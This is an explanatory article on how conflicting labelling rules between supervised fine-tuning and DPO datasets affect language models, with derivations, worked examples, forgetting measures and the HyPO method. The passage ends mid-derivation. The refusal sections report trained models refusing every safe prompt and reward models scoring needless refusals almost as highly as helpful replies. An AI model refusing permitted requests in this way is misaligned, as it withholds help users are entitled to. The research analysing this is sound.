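# Conflicting labels in supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation data, and what they do to a language model

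## What do supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation each learn from a label?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. Developers usually train one in three steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not consistently answer questions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. Finally, in preference training, people or other models mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards answers like the ones marked better.

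Different people often build the supervised fine-tuning and preference datasets, under different instructions, so the preference data can reward answers that the fine-tuning examples taught the model to avoid. This disagreement might explain why researchers have found models losing some of their earlier behaviour after preference training. Testing that explanation requires knowing exactly what each kind of label does to a model.

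The best-known early case of the three-step order is InstructGPT, a family of models from OpenAI. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and collected example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts, then rankings of model outputs for 33,000. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly a labeller would rate an answer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the fine-tuned model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This method works but is awkward to run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning and trains on the marked pairs directly. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his post-training course that it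 took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to find data and settings that made DPO work, after which open models adopted it quickly. The instruction-following versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3 were both trained with SFT and then DPO.

### The SFT loss

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ (its adjustable numbers) gives to the whole answer. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, taken in order. SFT minimises the loss

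$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the dataset of prompts and target answers and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. A log-probability of 0 would mean certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely answers. Each training step moves the parameters a little way along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in which the target's log-probability rises fastest.

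An SFT label trains the model to produce one particular answer. Raising that answer's probability lowers the total probability of all other answers, but the label doesn't mark any of them as bad. It also doesn't show which features of the target answer matter, so training on a short, correct, slightly curt answer reinforces shortness, correctness and curtness all at once.

### From Bradley–Terry to the DPO loss

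Preference training needs a theory of where the marks come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model allows for judges who sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer. Real judges do differ. The labellers who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

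The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. The judge prefers the better answer with probability 0.73 whether the answers score 2 and 1 or −8 and −9. Rafailov and colleagues state a general lemma that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the score of every answer changes no preference. So even perfect, unlimited comparisons cannot show whether the answers to a prompt were good.

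DPO starts from the same aim as the older reinforcement learning method, namely to find the model that earns the highest average reward after paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution,

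$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

in which the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

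$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels from that difference because it depends only on the prompt.

What remains is easiest to read with the idea of a margin. Let $y_w$ be the chosen response (marked better) and $y_l$ the rejected one. The margin under a model is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

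$$m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad m_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

Putting the reward formula into Bradley–Terry, and asking for the model under which the observed marks are most likely, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{DPO}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big].$$

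The loss falls as the model's margin grows beyond the reference model's margin. The larger the constant $\beta$, the less growth is needed to make the loss small, and the closer the model stays to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

The gradient shows what one pair does in one step:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

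Direct preference optimisation raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling each pair's update by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight shrinks as the model's margin between the two responses grows relative to the reference model's. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weight, its summaries of forum posts collapsed into a single word repeated over and over.

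### One prompt in both datasets

Suppose someone asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" The person who wrote the SFT data valued short factual answers and supplied "Yes, for about a month." SFT raises the model's log-probability for this answer from −15 to −9. Each unit of increase multiplies the probability by about 2.7, so the answer becomes about 400 times more likely.

The same question also occurs in the preference data, where the judge liked warmth. The chosen response is "Great question! Yes, you certainly can." The rejected one is "Yes, for about a month." The SFT model gives the chosen response −12 and the rejected one −9, so the reference margin is −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, training might then run as follows (all the numbers are invented):

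| Stage of DPO | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Excess over reference | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −12 | −9 | −3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Later | −11 | −18 | +7 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Later still | −10 | −27 | +17 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

By the second row, the log-probability of the plain answer has fallen by 9, more than the 6 it gained from SFT, while that of the chosen response has risen by only 1. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two. Log-probabilities of −19 for the chosen response and −26 for the plain answer would give the same loss of 0.31, even though the chosen response would be less likely than at the start.

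The weight in the first row would have been 0.50 whatever the reference margin was, because the model and the reference are identical when training starts. The first update would have the same weight even if the SFT model already favoured the warm answer. DPO measures change from the reference, regardless of which answer the model ranks first. This matters for pessimistic pairs, where the reference model gives the rejected response the higher likelihood.

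In this example the rejected answer is arguably the better one, because it contains the one fact the user could use. The preference record is still accurate, since it shows only that one judge, applying one standard, put one text above another. If the alternatives had been "No, rice cannot be frozen" and "No, and it is illegal", the judge would have had to choose one, and the record would have looked the same. A DPO label is a comparison, and the quality of the alternatives matters when training turns that comparison into behaviour.

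Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out how much it matters. Write $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ for how often an answer turns up among chosen responses and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ for how often it turns up among rejected ones. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from these two distributions (a simplification), the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

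The result holds whether or not the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. An answer that is equally common among the chosen and rejected responses has a ratio of one, so DPO doesn't directly raise or lower its probability, however good or bad it is. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Training on mediocre answers marked "better" will therefore make a good SFT model worse, even if every label is correct.

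The two kinds of label cannot contradict each other when every SFT target is also a chosen response in the preference data. This was the case in the dialogue experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, who had no SFT model to start from and made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. When the two datasets are built separately, their labels can conflict.

### Rules, conflicts and shifts

A labelling rule is the written or implicit criterion for what counts as a good answer in a dataset. "Be brief and give the fact" is the rule behind the SFT answer about rice, and "be warm" is the rule behind the preference pair. Rules can differ even within one project. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers put helpfulness first in the training data when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

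Two datasets are in label conflict when their labelling rules require different behaviour on the same or equivalent prompts. Distribution shift is a difference between datasets in prompts, style or the source of the answers, and it can occur with or without label conflict. There would have been only distribution shift if the preference data had consisted entirely of requests for poems. The same would be true if another model had written the answers about rice but the judge had still marked the brief factual one as better.

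The line is harder to draw in real data, because labels are visible and rules mostly are not. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) compared two parts of HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons, one rewarding helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They found no pairs with flipped labels and only 0.86% overlap in prompts, so they classed the relation as mainly distributional. That description is reasonable, but the check could hardly have found flipped pairs when the two parts shared almost no prompts. Even without shared prompts, a rule that favours refusing can clash with a rule that favours helping on requests that differ only in wording.

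### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting here means a measured decline, after a later training stage, in a behaviour or ability that the model had before that stage. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition, which covers default habits such as length and willingness to answer as well as factual knowledge. It adds that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. In the rice example, the model's loss of its brief answer is forgetting by this definition, but it is also exactly the change that the preference label was meant to produce. Such a decline is puzzling only if it spreads to prompts where the preference data did not contradict the fine-tuning data, or to abilities that neither rule was about.

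Researchers measure forgetting in four main ways, which can disagree.

Held-out loss is the SFT loss on examples kept out of training. On the rice answer, it would rise from 9 to 18 by the second row of the table. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) cover both stages by taking a weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses and measuring how far the trained model's total is above the lowest any single model could reach. Loss depends on wording, so a model that gives the same fact in other words looks worse. InstructGPT's SFT models kept improving in human ratings long after their held-out loss began to rise.

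Benchmarks test abilities directly. Ouyang and colleagues found that, after preference training, models scored lower than the original GPT-3 on tests including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and counted these drops as part of an "alignment tax". Results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Thede and colleagues report that an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained further on legal data gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test but lost 16.4% in multilingual robustness. Their suite draws on 28 benchmarks and reports each result as a percentage change from the starting model, treating changes smaller than 1% as no change and losses above 20% as catastrophic.

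When DPO follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the right baseline for measuring its effect is the fine-tuned model. Anyone who compares only the original and final models may blame DPO for damage that SFT caused. Thede and colleagues found an average loss of 12.7% after SFT on models that were already instruction-trained, compared with less than 3% after DPO. Applying DPO after SFT recovered part of the loss.

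A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. It tests what the model writes, but the judge also applies a labelling rule. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when the question also mentioned concision. Human raters preferred them 58% of the time. Given the same two answers to the rice question, a judge who likes warmth would report an improvement, while a judge who likes brevity would report forgetting.

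Bhandari and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO on one preference dataset and then on another, and evaluated it after each stage on fixed pairs from both. They measured the reward margin from the DPO loss, $\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$, with the original model as the reference throughout, and the relative accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which that margin is positive. When they trained on harmlessness first and helpfulness second, the reward margin on harmlessness pairs fell from 0.925 after the first stage to 0.707 after the second. Relative accuracy on those pairs fell from 67.0% to 61.4%, where 50% means no change from the original model.

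Averages like these can hide losses on some pairs behind gains on others, so Bhandari and colleagues also track each pair separately. They use the average log-probability per token for this, because the total falls as an answer gets longer. Margins are precise and take little compute, but they only measure how the model scores texts that someone else supplied. A shift in those scores may not show up in the answers the model writes itself.

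### The causal question

Disagreement between the two kinds of label could plausibly cause the forgetting seen after the second stage. In the rice example, the DPO gradient lowers the probability of the same sentence that SFT made more likely. But a model can also lose earlier behaviour when no labels conflict. Fernando and colleagues argue that a model gradually and inevitably forgets its first stage of training during the second because of distribution shift. The pull towards the reference model operates on the preference dataset's prompts, so it doesn't stop the model from drifting on other prompts. If Fernando and colleagues are right, forgetting would occur even if the two datasets agreed completely. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to keep the prompts and answers fixed and change only which answer is labelled as preferred.

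## How do two training sets for one model come to follow different labelling rules?

The fine-tuning and preference datasets for a real model usually differ in prompts, answers and labelling rules all at once. Anyone who attributes forgetting to a label conflict therefore first has to find the conflict in the data and separate it from differences that involve no contradiction.

### The fine-tuning answer marked as worse

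The clearest conflict occurs when, as in the rice example, the SFT target for a prompt is the rejected response in the preference data. One can find such cases by matching prompts across the two datasets and checking whether each SFT target is closer to the chosen or the rejected response. Exact matching misses paraphrases such as "Does cooked rice freeze well?", so the search also needs a measure of similarity in meaning. Somebody then has to read the near matches, because "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and "Can I refreeze cooked rice?" have almost the same wording but need different answers.

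Rejected responses often resemble SFT targets because developers commonly sample the answers for comparison from the SFT model itself. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from supervised models. A rejected sample may therefore be a poor imitation of the target. Annotators can reject "Yes, for about a year" in favour of "Yes, for about a month" without any change of rule. They can even reject the target itself under the rule that produced it, if the other answer is better. The direct way to test whether the rules differ is to give the same pairs, SFT targets included, to the people who wrote the SFT data and to the people who judged the preferences. If the two groups consistently prefer opposite answers, their rules differ.

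### Refusals

Rules about refusing conflict easily, because a model can't both decline a request and fulfil it. For example, the SFT target for "How do I pick a lock?" might be a polite refusal, while the preference raters choose an explanation of how pins and tumblers work. A similar preference for answers over refusals appears in public data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) analyses seven preference datasets with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an input as a short list of active features, many of them interpretable. One dataset comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors vote between answers from two models. Its users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

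In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model using two datasets that conflicted over refusals. They first fine-tuned it on synthetic examples that included ideal refusals, each a short apology and a statement that the model can't comply. They then ran reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on comparisons that people had ranked for helpfulness alone. After SFT, a medium-sized model gave an ideal refusal to 56% of the requests it should have refused outright, but after reinforcement learning it gave none. The final model was still moderately safer than one trained only on helpfulness data.

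The helpfulness data in that experiment contained no unsafe requests, so none of its comparisons contradicted an SFT refusal. The reward model applied the helpfulness rule to unsafe requests anyway, although no rater had done so, and gave similar scores to ideal refusals, clumsy refusals and forbidden content. The ideal refusals may therefore have disappeared because nothing in the second stage reinforced them, rather than because anything trained against them.

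To detect this kind of mismatch, one can sort the prompts by whether the model should refuse, then count refusals among the SFT targets, chosen responses and rejected responses in each group. Comparing the style of refusals requires a more detailed check. Mu and colleagues wrote 21 yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or criticises the user, and had a language model judge each one. The largest model they tried agreed with the researchers' own labels 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, so the choice of grader matters a good deal. Applying the same checklist to both training sets would show differences in how responses refuse as well as how often.

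### Correctness, length and tone

Two teams can both want good answers and still reward different things. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five open DPO datasets, one of which contains only programming tasks. In some of that dataset's pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one merely has more commentary. A developer who fine-tuned a model on bare, working code and then applied DPO with these pairs would unintentionally train it away from writing bare code.

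Most preference datasets record choices without reasons, so the rule has to come from the pattern of choices. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, do this by having a language model read each pair and decide which response shows more of some trait, such as verbosity or politeness. They then compare those decisions with the human votes, using a measure they call strength:

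$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the votes and the trait decisions agree, $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance (one half in this setting), and relevance is the share of pairs in which the comparison gives a definite choice. If the two answers differ in length in 80% of pairs, and voters pick the longer one in 60% of those, then $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the strength of verbosity is 0.16.

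That is also the value Findeis and colleagues report for verbosity in general Chatbot Arena data. Structured formatting scores 0.17, factual correctness 0.11, conciseness −0.09 and refusing to answer −0.05. Formatting may score higher than correctness without mattering more to voters, because strength can never exceed relevance and two answers probably differ in layout more often than in accuracy. Voters could likewise have a strong preference against refusals despite the small figure. If only 6% of pairs set a refusal against an answer, a strength of −0.05 would mean that voters picked the refusal about 8% of the time. The figures are also correlations, as Findeis and colleagues point out, and voters may not have intended to favour any particular trait.

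SFT data has no pairs, but one could create them by matching each SFT target with another model's answer to the same prompt and treating the target as the winner. One could then compute the same strengths. A trait with a positive sign in one dataset and a negative sign in the other would be a candidate for conflict. Opposite signs do occur between preference datasets. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that Reddit users favour jokes and informality, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and of PRISM, another research collection, disfavour them. The paper's method also separates the preferences a dataset could measure from those its annotators expressed. For example, if no pair contains a joke, we can't learn from the votes what annotators think of jokes.

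Another check is to train a model on one dataset alone and test it on the pairs in the other. Bhandari and colleagues evaluated their models this way after the first of their two training stages. Training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF lowered relative accuracy on the helpfulness pairs from the neutral 50% to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness lowered it on the harmlessness pairs to 41.1%. The two rules therefore conflict for that model, although a search for flipped labels found none. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a different collection whose parts have the same names, training on helpfulness raised accuracy on the harmlessness pairs to 73.5%. The names of criteria are evidently a poor guide to whether they conflict. The test can't identify the trait responsible, which might be something as simple as length.

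### Different prompts without contradiction

The two InstructGPT datasets contained quite different prompts, though one team of contractors labelled both. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts in the SFT training set, whereas customers supplied 80% of those in the comparison set. Ouyang and colleagues explain that early customers rarely sent the kind of instructions the project needed, so labellers had to write some to get it started. Labellers marked 0.9% of the SFT prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of the comparison prompts. These differences are a distribution shift and don't imply that the demonstrators and raters disagreed about any answer.

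The subject matter of public preference datasets varies too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines conversations, drawn from three datasets, in which the user makes a claim. Factual claims dominate in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment has relatively more claims about morals, relationships and the user's own character. A rater who applied one rule to both, such as "correct the user, but kindly", might reward blunt corrections in HH-RLHF and gentle ones in Community Alignment.

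Comparing topics, prompt lengths and sources is enough to show that two datasets differ. To show that they don't contradict each other, one has to compare answers within the same topic or have the SFT demonstrators relabel a sample of the preference pairs.

A large difference in prompts doesn't always harm a model. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same general-purpose SFT dataset, then trained both with DPO on the programming pairs. Both gained about 12 points on a coding test. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the Llama model fell from 55.0% to 45.1%, while the Qwen model went from 59.2% to 59.6%. Since the subject matter changed in the same way for both models, that change alone can't explain the Llama model's loss.

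### Noise inside the preference data

Some preference labels are accidental or arbitrary, because a tired rater clicked the wrong button or had to choose between two nearly identical answers. Djuhera and colleagues looked for such labels by scoring every pair with a separately trained reward model. In four of their five datasets, the higher-scored answer matched the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. They suspect that some of the mismatched choices were arbitrary or involved nearly identical answers.

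A reward model applies a rule learned from other people's preferences, so when its ranking differs from a rater's label, the cause may be an error or a difference in criteria. The distribution of these disagreements helps to tell the two apart. Errors should fall more or less at random, mostly on close pairs. If the disagreements instead cluster in pairs where the rater chose the longer answer, the rater and the reward model weight length differently. Having the same raters label the same pairs again, under the same instructions, gives a cleaner estimate of labelling noise.

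Having different judges label the same pairs shows how much depends on who does the judging. In MultiPref, a dataset built this way, Findeis and colleagues found strengths for verbosity of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in those from GPT-4-Turbo. All five sets favour longer answers. Switching from experts to a language model would have intensified this part of the rule without reversing it. (Where people differ for good reasons, calling the difference noise throws information away.)

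### Instructions that differ or leave gaps

The most obvious way for two training sets to follow different rules is for their labellers to get different written instructions. The InstructGPT project told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The SFT data and the comparisons were both training data, so this change didn't put them in conflict. In the evaluations, a slightly less truthful or harmless answer could still win if it was much more helpful and the request wasn't for a high-stakes use such as medical advice. Suppose a user asks for a diet to lose ten kilos in a month, and one answer is a detailed but risky plan while the other is a cautious outline. A labeller following the training priorities would probably rank the plan first, but under the evaluation instructions the outline should win.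 If a later team had reused those evaluation judgements as preference data, the conflict would have entered the training data.

Ouyang and colleagues say they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in evaluation because those were what they cared about most. They didn't do the same in training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse, and different applications carry different risks. They also worried that the model would learn to refuse innocent requests.

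Annotators fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. When Mu and colleagues had annotators rank answers to requests about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. The paper's policy is to give an empathetic apology and gently encourage the user to seek help, without specific resources. Those annotators would have ranked the hotline answer above an SFT target that followed this policy exactly.

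A gap can also do harm when every label is right. For a baseline that used human data, Mu and colleagues asked annotators to rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7 and to write an ideal answer. The ideal answers went into SFT and the ratings into the reward model, so the two stages shared annotators and guidelines for these safety prompts. A medium-sized model fine-tuned on the ideal answers refused only about a tenth of safe prompts, but the first model produced by reinforcement learning refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set.

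The instructions had asked for a diverse set of answers without specifying how many safe prompts should have a refusal among the bad ones, and only a third did. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model came to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful reply. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed the problem by including a refusal among the weaker answers to every safe prompt. DPO seems open to the same failure, because if no refusal appears among the rejected responses to safe prompts, no pair directly lowers the probability of refusing those prompts.

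### Guidelines that change while the data stays

Labelling projects last for months, and people revise their instructions as they learn. Ouyang and colleagues say that their instructions "evolved over the course of the project" as they gave feedback, amended confusing passages and got a better idea of what they wanted to measure. They also changed some of the questions they asked labellers, so not every prompt has an answer to every question. Unless a dataset records the date and instruction version for each label, nobody can later tell whether a conflicting label came from an old rule or a careless rater. With those records, researchers can easily detect a rule change by comparing labels on similar prompts before and after each revision.

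Old labels stay in use because replacing them costs money. Mu and colleagues describe a production setting where developers periodically retrain a chatbot to fit an updated policy, and they warn that safety data goes out of date as models improve and users change. They propose leaving the old data unchanged, turning the current policy into a score built from the yes-or-no statements described earlier, and adding that score to the reward during reinforcement learning.

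The added score was tested on a model whose fine-tuning data and reward model both included outdated safety examples. Without the score, the trained model refused too many safe requests. With it, refusals of safe requests fell by about 10 percentage points, safety improved, and the share of ideal refusals reached 75%, compared with 7% after SFT. The later stage was meant to overrule the earlier one, so a test of how often the model still gave the outdated SFT answers would have recorded forgetting that the developers wanted.

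### Different labellers and merged projects

Two labellers can apply the same policy differently, particularly when one of them is a machine. In the OpenAI experiments, people labelled each prompt for the human-data baseline as calling for an answer, a firm refusal or a gentler refusal, and an automatic system did the same for the rule-based method. The human labels matched 90% of the automatic labels that called for a firm refusal and 85% of those that called for an answer. A developer who used the human labels for SFT and the automatic labels for preference data would have given a noticeable minority of prompts conflicting labels, even though both sets were based on the same written policy.

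Labelling rules can also diverge because developers of open models often take preference data from projects unrelated to their SFT data. The datasets that Djuhera and colleagues studied include UltraFeedback, whose scores came from GPT-4, and HelpSteer, which averages several ratings of each answer. The largest, TuluDPO, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so a developer who uses it also adopts many of GPT-4's judgements. Developers of the leading proprietary models mostly don't disclose their preference pairs, so outsiders can't check those pairs for conflicts.

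SFT and DPO datasets from different sources can still work well together. Djuhera and colleagues applied the same DPO datasets to two models they had fine-tuned themselves and to six whose developers had done their own SFT. TuluDPO raised the average over 14 benchmarks for all eight. ORPO, another general-purpose mixture, raised it from 50.1 to 52.1 for the Llama model but lowered it from 46.6 to 45.7 for SmolLM3, a smaller open model. That drop may be due to a clash between ORPO and SmolLM3's fine-tuning data, but the two models also differ in size and pretraining. The benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they could easily miss changes in tone or in willingness to answer.

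Developers who merge datasets can apply one labelling rule to all of them. To build the UltraMix mixture, Djuhera and colleagues kept only pairs in which their reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one, and also filtered by prompt quality and task type. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave higher average scores on all eight models. None of the filters compares pairs with the SFT data, so a pair whose rejected response is an SFT answer can stay in the mixture if the reward model scores that answer lower.

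## How often do preference labels contradict the fine-tuned model, and what does DPO do then?

Anyone who has the fine-tuned model can quickly estimate how much the labels in the fine-tuning and preference datasets disagree by counting the pessimistic pairs, those on which the model gives the rejected response the higher likelihood. Comparing the labels directly takes careful reading.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted the pessimistic pairs among the roughly 61,000 in UltraFeedback's training set. They computed the reference margin under three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained base model, the same model after SFT on the UltraChat conversations, and the SFT model after further preference training with SimPO. SimPO is a method related to DPO that has no reference model and trains on the model's own margin. Stronger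 models had fewer pessimistic pairs, but even the SimPO model had about 45%, only slightly below the 50% or so expected if a model's likelihoods were unrelated to the labels.

### Premature satisfaction

DPO gives a pair less weight as the model's margin rises above the reference margin. On a pessimistic pair, where the reference model assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, the weight can therefore become small while the model still ranks the two responses the wrong way round. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

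In their example, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference margin is −3, so the rejected response starts out about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. The weight starts at 0.5, as it does for every pair in DPO. If training then raises the model's margin to −1, the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely, but the margin is now 2 above the reference, so the weight falls to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.119$. The table extends the example and adds the weight the pair would get if the reference margin were zero.

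| Model's margin | Likelier response | DPO weight | Weight with a reference margin of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Rejected, 20 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −1 | Rejected, 2.7 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0 | Neither | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| +1 | Chosen, 2.7 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The weight never reaches zero, so with enough training the model would still come to favour the chosen response. If each step moves the margin in proportion to the weight, raising it from −3 to 0 takes DPO between five and six times as many steps as it would with a reference margin of zero.

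The example overstates the effect at the settings people normally use, because the weight depends on $\beta$ times the gain in margin. Yuan and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01 in their own direct comparison, where a gain of 2 lowers the weight only from 0.500 to 0.495. The margin would have to grow by 200 for the weight to fall to 0.119. Whole answers have margins much further from zero than −3, because the margin sums log-probabilities over hundreds of tokens. The weight can therefore still fall appreciably, but less abruptly than in the table.

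The slowdown comes from DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty protects the SFT answer whether that answer is good or bad, so the slowdown is a fault only when the preference label is the better one. The penalty also means that DPO changes earlier behaviour less than a method without a reference model would, at least on the pairs where the two stages disagree.

Image generators seem to have the same difficulty. Hong, Paul and colleagues report in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* that, for the same amount of data, a larger mismatch between the preference data and the reference model makes it harder for the generator to adapt, for example to a new artistic style.

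### HyPO

Yuan and colleagues propose a small change to the loss, which they call Hybrid-DPO or HyPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - \max\{0,\, m_{\text{ref}}\})\big)\Big].$$

HyPO replaces the reference margin with zero when it is negative, which gives the weights in the last column of the table. Otherwise, its loss is the same as the ordinary DPO loss. SimPO drops the reference model for every pair, but Yuan and colleagues warn in their conference slides that a model trained without one may over-optimise and lose basic linguistic ability.

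In their cleanest test, they trained the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback twice, once with DPO and once with HyPO, with all other settings the same. They then measured the agreement rate, the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher likelihood. It was 55.9% after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO, so the two models still ranked 44.1% and 39.6% of the pairs against their labels.

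The HyPO model also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Its length-corrected win rate was 28.8%, against 24.3% for DPO. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses improved ordinary DPO by less, giving a win rate of 26.1% and an agreement rate of 56.3%.

Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four models and two benchmarks. That figure comes from a version of HyPO that also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and requires the model's margin to exceed the clipped reference margin by a further 10. For the two Llama models, this version beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points on AlpacaEval. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the change to the loss accounts for only a little over half of the gain.

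These win rates measure how well a model has learned the preference rule, particularly since GPT-4 both scored UltraFeedback and judged the benchmark. They don't measure whether the model kept what it had learned before. Yuan and colleagues checked this with six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and the full version of HyPO had the highest average for three of the four models. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, HyPO lowered the scores of all four models, by between 0.6 and 4.5 points. DPO lowered the scores of three, but raised the Llama base model's score from 50.3% to 54.7%, while HyPO lowered it to 49.7%. The comparison can't separate the effects of the clipping and the SimPO reference.

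HyPO also relies on the preference labels being right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the reference model ranks a pair correctly but the label is wrong, HyPO trains hard on the wrong label and may amplify noise more than DPO does. How much this matters depends on how DPO and HyPO behave when raters disagree with one another.

### When raters are split

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of raters prefer B. Write $m$ for the log-probability of B minus that of A, and let $d = \beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$. B is the chosen response in a share $p$ of the records and the rejected one in the rest, so the average DPO loss is

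$$-\,p \log \sigma(d) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-d).$$

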